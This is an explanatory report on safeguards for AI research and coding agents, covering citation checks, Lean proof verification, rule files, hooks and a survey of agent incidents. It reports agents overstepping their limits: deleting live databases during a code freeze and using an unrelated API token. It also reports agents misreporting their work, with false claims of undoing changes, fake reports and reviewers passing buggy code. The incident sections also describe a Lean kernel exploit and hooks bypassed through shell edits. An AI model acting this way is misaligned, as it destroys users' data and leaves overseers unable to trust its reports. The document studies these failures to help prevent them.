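Outsiders would have trouble finding the unreported specifications. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of these systems release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records that show whether a reported number came from that code.

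Pedro Sant'Anna, an econometrician at Emory University, has the most elaborate setup. *My Claude Code Setup* explains that his agent logs every specification it tries when analysing data, which addresses the problem Cunningham found. For documents such as lecture slides, a critic agent that can read files but not edit them lists faults, and a fixer agent repairs them. They repeat this until two rounds produce no new findings, or for at most five rounds. For a paper, another agent with a fresh context checks the draft's citations and numbers, and a separate audit compares the numbers in the text with the scripts' output.

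Sant'Anna lets only ordinary scripts block a commit. AI reviewers write reports, and a person decides what to do about them. This is partly because, in a June 2026 test, Sant'Anna's review agents looked for 20 bugs planted in working code, found none and reported that everything was fine. One bad result doesn't show that AI reviewers are useless, but nothing in their report distinguished it from a correct report on code without bugs. Since then, the routine for adding a check has included planting errors to see whether the check finds them.

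Sant'Anna also separates questions that a single "all checks pass" result can conflate. Code may reproduce the published numbers but implement the wrong estimator, or implement the right estimator on data that can't support a causal claim. The whole system has 18 agents and 37 rules, and Sant'Anna advises newcomers to start with a rule file and two or three routines. Other work builds on this system, including another economist's guide, *Building Claude Code Workflow for Economics Scholars*, so similar setups in economics were not always developed independently.

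### Does the cited work exist, and does it say this?

AI models sometimes invent references, so researchers who use AI to find or format citations have to check that each cited work exists and that it supports the claim.

To check that a cited work exists, someone looks up its title or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) and compares the authors, year and journal. Finding the title is not enough, because an invented reference can use a real one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, gives an example with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. The people listed are all prominent in the field, so a reader who knows their work might not be suspicious. From 464 candidates, the researchers confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. At the largest conference studied, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to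 17 in 2026.

Larger counts show the same increase. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two studies of about 2.5 million papers each. In biomedicine, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references. The share of papers with at least one rose about tenfold, from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in early 2026. The true rate is probably higher, because the study verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and an invented reference may well have neither. Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared during 2025 in the four collections they studied.

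Researchers who work on language models make the same mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked everything published at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

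Published errors can increase even while models improve, if many more authors use the models and don't look the references up, so these figures don't show that the models are getting worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and the newer GPT-4 invented 18%. Both models are long obsolete. An invented reference in print is fairly clear evidence that the authors didn't look it up, because anyone who tried to open the work would have failed. Most papers in these counts have no invented references, so checking is either common or usually unnecessary, but the counts can't show which.

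The second check takes longer because someone has to open the work and find the passage. A real paper may show something weaker than the citing author claims, or the opposite. Sant'Anna's setup has a reviewer to catch slides that claim more than the cited paper proves. None of the counts above includes such cases, so they understate how often citations fail.

Journals hold authors responsible for their references, whichever tool supplied them. Tom Pepinsky, a journal editor who sees false citations "all the time", argues in *False Citations Are Fraud* that submitting research that contains them is fraud.

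### What Lean can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger check in Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to verify every step. A small program called the kernel does the verification. If the kernel is sound and accepts a proof, the theorem, exactly as written, follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (basic assumptions) in the file and its imports. Code, by contrast, can run without errors and still give a wrong answer.

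Nobody has to read a proof to believe it if the proof assistant Lean has checked it. In July 2026 a correspondent sent the mathematician Kevin Buzzard a 12-page counterexample found by an AI. As Buzzard recounts in *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he replied that he was not reading AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he heard that Anthropic's model Fable had produced one. Buzzard had reason to be wary of his own reading, since he had recently gone through another AI-written document and missed an error that an AI then found.

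How thoroughly a Lean proof should be checked depends on how far one trusts its source. In everyday use, a blue double check mark in the editor is enough, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. But the mark can appear even if the proof relies on an earlier theorem with a gap, which Lean users mark with the word "sorry". A command that lists every axiom the proof depends on exposes such gaps. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, because they may exploit a weakness in the system. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves that statement.

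Even this can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers fixed the bug within an hour of the formal report, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. It had allowed a proof of any statement to pass, even with comparator, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). A separately written checker did not have this bug but had another, and a proof could be built to exploit both. Running a second checker is still worthwhile for the same reason as Cunningham's second language, but it gives less protection against a proof designed to exploit bugs in both checkers.

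A more ordinary danger is a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes a case from a project on prime numbers. GitHub Copilot had translated an inequality into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proving system, quickly proved the Lean version. The statement looked right and Lean accepted it, but Lean rounds down when it divides one natural number by another, so 3/2 became 1 and the term n^(3/2) became n. Tao thinks he probably hadn't reviewed the translation carefully enough. He adds that a human formaliser might have found the lemma suspiciously easy to prove, whereas an AI tool may not detect this.

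The kernel can't catch this because it has no access to what the mathematician meant. A person still has to read the statement, its assumptions and the definitions it uses, though *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that this is much less reading than the whole proof. The definitions matter as much as the statement because a familiar word or symbol may mean something slightly different in the file, as the division sign did here. Tao regards his case as a minor delay, because the mistake would have surfaced when someone tried to use the inequality in a later step. A project's final theorem has no later step that could expose a mistake, so its statement needs the most careful reading.

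## What do people write in the rule files they give their agents?

Most of what people write in rule files describes the project, such as how to name things, which libraries to use, and how to run the tests. A much smaller part is for checking the agent's work or limiting what it may do.

Rule files are useful evidence because developers don't write them to please researchers, and many are in public repositories, where anyone can see what a developer thought the agent needed to know and when they added it. But many developers start with an AI-written draft and edit it, so a line in a rule file doesn't always mean that a user saw a need for it. Public repositories also leave out any instructions that developers keep in their personal settings.

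### What the rules are about

The most detailed count comes from *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), which splits the rule files of 83 open-source projects into 7,310 rules and sorts them by subject. The projects' developers used one of five code editors built around AI, most often Cursor.

| Category | Share of rules | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Code implementation | 26.3% | Naming, formatting, use of a framework |
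| Workflow and project management | 26.0% | Steps before a commit, documentation, where files go |
| Architecture and design | 18.5% | Languages and libraries, design principles |
| Quality assurance | 17.7% | Tests, security, code quality, logging |
| Working with the AI | 11.5% | The agent's behaviour, answers and tools |

Several of these categories include safeguards that users wrote themselves. Testing accounts for 8.8% of all rules, security for 4.0% and code review for 0.7% (about 53 rules across the 83 projects). Rules about the agent's behavior, such as not presenting guesses as facts, make up 5.7%, and rules about its use of tools make up 1.1%.

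These shares give only a rough idea of how many rules are checks. One testing rule requires the agent to add unit and integration tests "as appropriate", but not to run them before it reports success. On the other hand, Cai and colleagues counted an instruction to run the tests before every commit as a workflow rule.

The low figure for code review is unsurprising, since developers mostly read the agent's code themselves and don't need a rule file to do that. Four fifths of these projects also had only one or two contributors, so there was often no colleague to review the code.

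A subject with few rules can still be important. Cai and colleagues also surveyed 99 practitioners, who rated rules about system architecture highest, at 4.25 out of 5, though only 2.7% of the rules in the repositories concern architecture. One rule about how the parts of a system fit together may be more useful than many rules about naming.

Security instructions are also rare in a larger sample. Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 rule files from 1,925 repositories and found test procedures in 75.9% of them, security in 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. They conclude that developers use these files to get agents working and provide few guardrails for the resulting code.

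Another possibility is that developers handle security outside their rule files. In the projects that Cai and colleagues studied, developers changed only about 21 security rules, and 13 of those changes were deletions. The researchers suspect that people give up on instructions like "write secure code", which are too vague for a model to follow reliably, and use scanning tools instead. Switching to scanning tools would be sensible, but 13 deletions are weak evidence that developers are doing it.

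Many rules repeat a check that the project already has. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked for common faults in the rule files of 100 popular projects. In 62% of the files, they found rules of the kind enforced by linters, which are programs that check code for style and common errors. These rules take up space and don't show that a safeguard is missing. They also judged 42% of the files too long, using a limit of 200 lines. Anthropic recommends staying below that length because Claude follows longer files less well.

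### Do people write rules because agents make mistakes?

Developers say they change their rule files to correct AI errors, but the files' history seems to contradict this. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 77.8% of respondents gave this reason, more than chose any other. Yet the researchers classified only 32 of 504 changes to rule files (6.3%) as corrections. More than half of the changes added something new. About 29% extended the rules, for instance to a new part of the project, and 27% supplied background that the agent lacked.

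Cai and colleagues attribute this to negativity bias, because an agent's errors are annoying and developers remember them better than routine additions. That may be part of it, but the two results also aren't directly comparable, because the survey counts people and the repository data counts changes. A developer who writes nine rules for a new payment module, and one more after the agent makes a mistake, can truthfully tick "correcting errors" even though only one change in ten was a correction.

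The method also makes corrections hard to find. Of the 1,540 changes, the researchers kept only the 504 for which three language models agreed that the reason was clear from the commit message or from other files changed at the same time. When a developer adds rules for a new module, the module's files are often in the same commit. A correction may leave no such trace, because the developer can notice the error while talking to the agent and fix it before committing anything.

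Even a correction that was included in the 504 could be mistaken for something else. The researchers identified corrections by prohibitions such as "do NOT" or by commit messages that mentioned a fix. In the billing example, the user wrote down the contract rule because the agent had guessed the wrong date, but in the repository the rule would look like background about the firm's contracts. Many real rules are probably both background and correction, so 6.3% is likely too low.

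So the survey and repository results conflict less than they appear to. People often write a rule after an agent makes a mistake, and the rule often states a fact the agent couldn't have known.

When developers correct an agent, they mostly add a rule and leave the old ones unchanged, as they did in 22 of the 32 corrections. Li and Kashiwa likewise found that rule files grow through small, frequent additions. Over time, these additions can produce contradictory instructions, another fault that dos Santos and colleagues describe.

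### Few projects go beyond a rule file

Rule files are by far the most common way to configure an agent in a shared project. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) found 2,853 established open-source projects on GitHub that had some configuration for AI coding tools in February 2026. Of these, 90.6% had a rule file.

Only 158 projects had skills, which are folders of instructions for one kind of task that the agent loads when it considers them relevant. Only 131 had subagents, which are separate agents with their own context that take over part of the work. Hooks were also rare. Even the skills were mostly advice, since 514 of the 601 found had no scripts or other files besides the instructions.

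The researchers counted only projects that had configured something, so the 90.6% doesn't show that nearly everyone who uses agents writes rules. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) covers repositories where agents had been active before August 2025. It estimates that 21.7% of these repositories had at least one of the five mechanisms it looked for, though among the most popular repositories about two thirds did. Repositories that used any mechanism typically had one or two.

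That estimate may be out of date, and it can't include hooks or instructions that developers keep on their own computers. Still, it suggests most projects where agents worked had no shared safeguards of this kind, so their developers relied on the defaults and on whatever they checked by hand. It also means the evidence on rule files comes from a minority of projects, probably the more careful ones.

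### Do agents follow the rules?

Agents follow many of the rules, but not reliably. Cai and colleagues took 160 rules that left visible traces in a project's files and had a language model judge compliance in up to five commits before and after each rule was added or changed. Average compliance rose from 49.1% to 72.1%. It was highest, at 76%, in the commit that added or changed the rule, and fell to about 65% four or five commits later.

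The effect depended on the rule's subject. Compliance with rules about dependencies (the outside packages a project uses) rose from 33% to 98%, while compliance with documentation rules rose only from 34% to 40%. The researchers suggest that a rule works better if it names a file and a condition, such as requiring anyone who changes the interface code to also update a particular document.

These figures don't show that the rules caused the improvement, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who wants to set every package to a specific version may write the rule and correct the files by hand in the same commit. Compliance would then rise even if the agent ignored the rule. In the survey, 18 of the 99 practitioners reported that the AI often ignores rules or that rules have unwanted side effects.

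*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) covers only commits made by agents. For each instruction, the researchers generated a small script to detect whether a commit complied with it, then ran the script on commits that agents had made while the instruction was in the rule file. Agents complied more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they never followed.

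Faulty scripts may explain some of the "never" cases. A language model wrote the scripts, and the researchers accepted a script if it passed two of ten test cases and broadly agreed with another script. The study also did not compare these agents with ones that never received the instruction, so some of the compliance may be what the agents would have done anyway.

In an experiment reported in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) worded the same rule in four ways and added it to the rule files for 86 programming tasks. The rule required a marker comment in every Python function the agent added or changed. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

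| Wording | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct ("Add the comment...") | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Direct, with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| Conditional ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify... without...") | 70.7% | 17.3% |

The difference between the direct wording and the prohibition could be due to chance for Opus 5, the stronger model, but it is very large for Sonnet 5. The researchers tested only one sentence in each style, though, and "never add a function without the comment" is a clumsy way to ask for an extra step. A simple ban might work better. Even with the best wording, the stronger model broke the rule in more than a fifth of sessions. Two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), tested in a different harness, never followed the rule more than 21% of the time.

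Agents seem to have particular trouble with rules that require them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tests four agents on open-source projects' policies for AI contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing that an AI had written the code, but never followed rules that required them to refuse the task or hand it to a person.

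One reason is that they opened the file with the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. However, quoting the ban on AI contributions in the prompt hardly helped. Three agents still never refused, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused at most 10% of the time. This is an extreme case, because obeying the ban meant refusing the task the user had just assigned. Most prohibitions in rule files require much less. But the result suggests that a written ban is weakest when it conflicts with the task.

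Skills can fail earlier, because the agent sees only a skill's name and description until it decides to load the rest. How often agents load a skill when they should is still largely unknown. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Roulette*, plan to measure this in 20,400 trials with two models in four harnesses, but they have published only the design so far. They cite an earlier test of 600 skills in which 64 descriptions did not trigger the skill. They also calculate that if a task needs four skills and the agent loads each one independently with a probability of 60%, it loads all four only about 13% of the time.

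### Do rule files improve the result?

An agent can follow its rules without doing the task any better. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the rule files that the projects' developers had written. The files improved the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be due to chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. AI-generated rule files slightly lowered the success rate and raised the cost by 20% or more, on these tasks and on a standard set of 300 others.

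The agents did respond to the files. With a rule file, they ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. When the file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The agents were working alone, so developers couldn't have produced this effect by hand, as they could have in the projects that Cai and colleagues studied.

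The design of the experiment may explain part of the result. Success meant passing a set of tests, so a rule about naming or formatting could hardly affect it. The researchers also had an AI rewrite every task description to specify the expected behaviour precisely. In the billing example, that would be like putting the contract rule in the request, so repeating it in a rule file would make no difference. The experiment shows that rule files do little for an agent that already knows exactly what the user wants, but not how much they help when the request leaves out a necessary fact, such as the contract rule.

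Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions. On that advice, the file should include the contract rule but mostly leave out descriptions of the folders.

### "Do not edit database migrations"

Suppose the billing firm wants to store each customer's billing day in its database. The agent needs a migration, a script that changes a database's structure, for example by adding a column. A database normally runs each migration once, in order, and records which ones it has run. The firm's live database ran the migration that creates the customer table years ago.

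If the agent adds the new column by editing the old migration, the live database will never get the column. The tests will still pass because they build a fresh database from the edited file. The billing script will then crash on the live system when it queries the missing column. The agent should leave the old migration alone and write a new one.

The user could add "Do not edit database migrations" to the rule file. This takes a few seconds and covers every way of changing the file. But the agent may not follow the rule, especially since the old migration is the obvious place to add a column to the customer table. A cautious agent might also think the rule forbids creating migrations, avoid the folder altogether, and change the live database directly, which is worse. If the agent breaks the rule, nothing blocks the edit or alerts the user, who finds out by spotting the file in the diff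 or when billing fails.

A better version would be: "To change the database, add a new file to the migrations folder. Leave existing files alone, because the live database has already run them." This tells the agent what to do instead, and the reason helps with cases the rule doesn't mention, such as a migration the user wrote an hour ago and hasn't run yet. The rule is still only advice, as was the rule file that Dhuri (2026) tested on four agents in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. In that test, a separate gate blocked the forbidden requests that reached it.

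In Claude Code, the user can enforce the rule with a hook, a script set to run just before the agent uses a tool. Destefanis explains that the hook can inspect the planned action and stop it, either by ending with exit code 2 (a number that a program returns when it finishes) or by returning a decision to deny. The user's script would check the path of the file that the agent is about to edit and block the edit if the file is in the migrations folder, whether or not the model follows the rule.

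One way the hook itself can fail is by never running, since it fires only for the tools that the user has listed. If the user lists only the editing tool, the agent can still change the file with a shell command such as sed, which replaces text in files. The agent doesn't have to be trying to evade the hook, because sed is an ordinary way for some agents to edit. Gloaguen and colleagues treat it as Codex's counterpart to Claude Code's editing tool.

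The script can also block too much. If it blocks every change in the folder, it also blocks the new migration, which was the right solution, so it has to check whether the file already exists. Even then, it will block a harmless correction to a migration written an hour ago unless the user gives it a way to check which migrations the live database has run. A user who runs into this a few times may switch the hook off.

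The third failure is the hardest to notice. The script doesn't block anything if it crashes and ends with a different exit code, or if someone renames the migrations folder without updating the script. The edit goes through, and a user who believes the hook protects the old migrations may check the diff less carefully than one who never had a hook.

Destefanis recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time, and written instructions for anything that depends on judgement. The migrations case needs both, because a script can identify an old file, but written instructions have to explain what to do instead and when an exception is reasonable. The user should also test the hook by asking the agent to change an old migration, once with the editing tool and once with a shell command, much as Sant'Anna plants errors to see whether a new check finds them. If the shell command gets through,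 a script that checks the finished diff for changes to old migrations would catch the change whichever tool the agent used, provided the script runs before the change reaches the live system.

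## What safeguards do people add after an incident?

After an agent deletes data or breaks a live system, people mostly limit what its tools can do, and less often write another instruction. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents as tests. For about half of the tests, they also tried fixes from the incident reports or the vendors. About 60% of the runs with a fix used a limit in the tools, such as a list of permitted commands, a spending cap or a password that opens fewer systems. About 16% used instructions, labels on untrusted text or a second model that monitors the first. Some of the incidents were attacks, so these shares are only a rough guide to what people do after an accident.

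### Five incidents

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a web app with the agent on Replit, a platform that also hosted the app's database. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told him, wrongly, that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) would not restore the data. According to NDTV, Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

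The agent could delete live data because it did its development work on the same database as the live site. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered a refund. According to SFist (2025), he also announced separate databases for development and production, and better rollback. Replit recovered the data, according to press coverage quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post. Lemkin wrote that he would never trust Replit again. Replit was better placed than its user to prevent a repeat, because it ran the agent, the app and the database.

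*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a September 2025 case, taken from a user's bug report, in which an agent's false report made things worse. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live application on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, and told it to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the application would not start. When the developer objected, the agent claimed to have undone the change and said the diff was empty. Checking the diff would have shown that the change was still there. The agent also added a package without checking that it would run on Cloudflare, which crashed the live system. The developer had to do an emergency rollback and lost several hours.

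An agent can also lose files while doing what the user asked. In 2026 a user of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer tasks, reported that it had destroyed documents while reorganising them. iCloud had moved the documents' contents to Apple's servers and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. Wang and colleagues recreated this case, and both Codex and Claude Code lost the files in all three of their runs.

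In late April 2026 Jer Crane, whose company PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, gave a routine task to Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem and found an API token (a key for sending commands to an online service) in an unrelated file, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026). It then deleted the live database with one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway's system deleted the backups too and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway's chief executive helped restore data within an hour of joining the online discussion, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's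 Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

In a similar incident in July 2026, a developer gave an agent broad access to the live database of a personal web project and told it to run whatever commands it needed to fix problems with structure and content. Ten minutes later every table was empty, according to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), a post by the security company Secure.com. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes what is probably the same case, and reports that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken the live database for a test one and that backups restored only part of the data.

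| Incident | Task and access | What the agent did | What was missing or failed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build a web app, with access to the live database | Deleted the database during a freeze | Nothing enforced the freeze, and development shared the live database | Replit recovered the data and began separating databases; Lemkin said he would never trust Replit again |
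| Cloudflare Workers, September 2025 | Add code to a live application without changing existing code | Changed a configuration file, falsely reported undoing it, and crashed the application | Nobody checked the change before release | Emergency rollback and a bug report |
| iCloud documents, 2026 | Reorganise documents, with the ability to delete them | Copied empty placeholders and deleted the originals | No check that the copies had any contents | Bug report; a newer Claude model avoided the error in a test |
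| PocketOS, April 2026 | Routine staging task, with a token for the live system in reach | Used the token to delete the live database | The token could delete live data, and the backups went with it | Railway's chief executive helped restore data |
| Personal web project, July 2026 | Fix structure and content, with broad access to the live database | Emptied every table | Access was too broad, and the backups were incomplete | Partial recovery from backups |

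In these cases, the people affected first tried to get their data or service back. The clearest new safeguard came from a vendor, Replit, which separated its databases.

### What do larger collections show?

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports in six rounds of web searches and checked each against the most detailed source they could open, such as a company's postmortem or the victim's own account. They corrected 76 reports, usually for a wrong number, date or model name. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 had caused harm in practice, and 62 of those involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases.

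Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source for *The Agent Incident Registry* and had 487 records after merging duplicate reports. Most concern attacks, security flaws or researchers' demonstrations. In 92 records, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those incidents caused real harm. The authors disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

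Two collections rely mainly on bug reports. Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures. They rated 326 as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm.

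Zhong and colleagues also recorded the aftermath of confirmed harm and demonstrated attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent and 31% were easy to reverse, for instance with version control. Among cases where the agent's reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers a narrower subject in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, including 18 from METR's own tests and 21 from Anthropic's safety documents. Such cases matter for judging whether models are trustworthy, but most of the accidents above would not qualify, because the agent seems to have misunderstood the situation.

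The collections overlap, so their totals can't be added together. But each collection shows that agents often do harm during ordinary work, with no attacker involved.

### Would a person have made the same mistake?

One way to sort the causes is to imagine a careful contractor with the same task, access and information as the agent.

At PocketOS, a human contractor would probably have asked about the mismatched credential instead of using a key from an unrelated file, so that part of the failure was the agent's. But a person who deleted the database by mistake would also have lost the backups, because Railway's system deleted both together.

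In the Replit case, a contractor would probably have respected the freeze, but a shared database is dangerous for anyone. In Wang and colleagues' version, the project's tests recreate a table in the live database, so anyone who runs them to check a fix wipes 1,206 records. Current models did this in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database, none of 15 runs lost any data.

A person could easily have caused the iCloud loss, since copying a folder and deleting the original is a normal way to move files. The false report in the Cloudflare case is harder to excuse, because a developer who says a change is gone has usually checked.

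Some failures come from how agents work. An agent can lose the main condition of a job halfway through, which a human assistant would be unlikely to do. A user of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The harness dropped that instruction when it summarised the conversation, and the agent then deleted more than 200 emails.

Wang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of the 72 incidents that did actual harm. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy. In another 21, it did roughly what the user had asked but took a drastic step that would normally need someone's approval or a limit. It broke an explicit rule in only seven, so the well-known Replit incident, in which the agent defied a direct order, is not typical.

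Zhong and colleagues assigned more than one cause to many of their 290 reports. The harness was a cause in 218, the model in 168 and the user's approval habits in 105. The harness figure probably overstates its role in actual accidents, because 83 of the reports describe a weakness that had not yet been shown to hurt anyone.

A better model would not fix everything. It might have asked before using the PocketOS token, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 already avoids the iCloud mistake in the rebuilt case. But a token that can delete the live database would still be dangerous, whoever used it.

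### Which fixes would have helped?

Adding a rule is the easiest response to an incident, but it doesn't seem to help much. Wang and colleagues reran the rebuilt incidents that each model repeated most often, changing one thing at a time. Without any change, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of runs.

| Change | Runs with harm, across five models |
|---|---|
| Repeat the existing rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
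| Provide a safe way to do the task, without mentioning it | 67–100% |
| Mention the safe way in the task | 17–60% |
| Add a neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83–98% |
| Warn of the hazard and its consequence after each tool output | 2.5–62% |

The warning worked best with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in only one of 40 runs. In the Replit case, the warning states that the tests drop the production database, a fact the agent had missed or ignored. With the instruction "make no changes during the freeze", the agent has to work out that running the tests counts as a change.

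Someone who has just lost a database knows exactly what hazard caused the loss and is well placed to write a warning about it, but that warning won't protect them from hazards they haven't discovered yet.

Limits on access cover more of the unknown cases than instructions, labels or a monitoring model do. The five models caused harm in 26 of 730 runs (just under 4%) with fixes that limit the tools, and in 26 of 198 runs (13%) with the other fixes. Researchers tested the two kinds of fix on different incidents, so the gap may partly exist because the limits were tested on easier cases. No harm occurred in the 135 runs where a simulated user had to confirm actions, but that user approved only what the task called for, and a tired person may approve more.

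Where the limit is applied also matters. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a collection of recommended practices with supporting cases, cites a forum post about a Railway database that an agent wiped in nine seconds. The poster asked how to tell destructive curl calls from legitimate ones. Curl is a common program for sending requests to online services, and the same program can check a server's status or delete a database. A filter that checks only the program's name can't distinguish between these requests. If the agent's access token doesn't permit deletion, the service will refuse the request whichever program the agent uses.

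For PocketOS, these safeguards would mean giving the staging environment its own token, keeping live tokens out of files the agent can read, and storing a backup where no token in the project can delete it. The first two would make the accident less likely, and the third would let the company recover from a deletion whatever its cause. All three would also protect the company from a careless employee.

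Safeguards also help only if users keep them on in daily use. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off the protection against deleting files so that the agent could remove duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### What do incident writeups leave out?

Writeups can't show how often agents cause such losses, because people don't publish accounts of sessions in which nothing went wrong. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026. But more people used agents in 2026, and journalists gave agents more attention, so the risk per session may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

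In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues examined logs of 20,574 ordinary work sessions that developers had made public. They found 16,118 episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained. About 90% of these did no more than waste effort or reduce trust, and 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions.

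That figure is rough. A language model rated the severity of each episode, and its ratings matched those of human experts on just 64% of a sample. The method also misses any damage that the developer didn't mention in the conversation, and people who publish their logs may be unusually careful. Still, the figure suggests that irreversible damage is rare in any one session but will happen regularly when millions of people use agents.

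How common constraint violations appear depends on the source. In the same logs, agents violated a developer's explicit constraint in 38% of the episodes, whereas Wang and colleagues gave this as the main cause in only about 10% of incidents with real harm. The two teams labelled their cases differently, but many violations in the logs were also minor ones that people rarely write up, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to.

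Slow losses are easy to miss too. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent chose an expensive database without warning the developer, who received a bill for $2,400 six months later, when about $30 would have been enough. By contrast, some headlines report losses that took seconds, such as nine seconds for PocketOS or TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. Crane's post about PocketOS had 4.5 million views, but knowing of such incidents is not associated with closer approval of agents' actions.

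*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) includes one research group's catalogue of incidents from four agent systems that the group built for the earth sciences. It lists only incidents that someone recorded at the time or could trace to a specific session, log or published file, including data errors that had gone unnoticed for long periods. A log like this can catch more of the failures that are easy to miss, even if they don't make a good story, but this one covers a single group and leaves out the sessions that went well.

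Writeups are also poor evidence that a safeguard works. If an access token with limited permissions stops a deletion, there is usually no incident to report. Kumar and colleagues found that the sources for 390 of their 487 records gave no information about how safeguards had performed. Reports also tend to omit the conversation before the harmful step, which is one reason Wang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the deletions.

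People who describe an incident may have an interest in who gets the blame. Crane, writing as lifeof_jer, blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. That may be fair, but the token was in PocketOS's own files. News reports attributed an outage at Amazon's cloud service to a coding agent that had decided to delete and recreate an environment, while Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true, since the agent may have made a bad decision that the access controls should have blocked.

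People sometimes blame an agent for a human mistake. In October 2026, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reported the same. According to Wang and colleagues, the broadcaster's own investigation found human error, and they count this as one of two reports that their sources contradicted.

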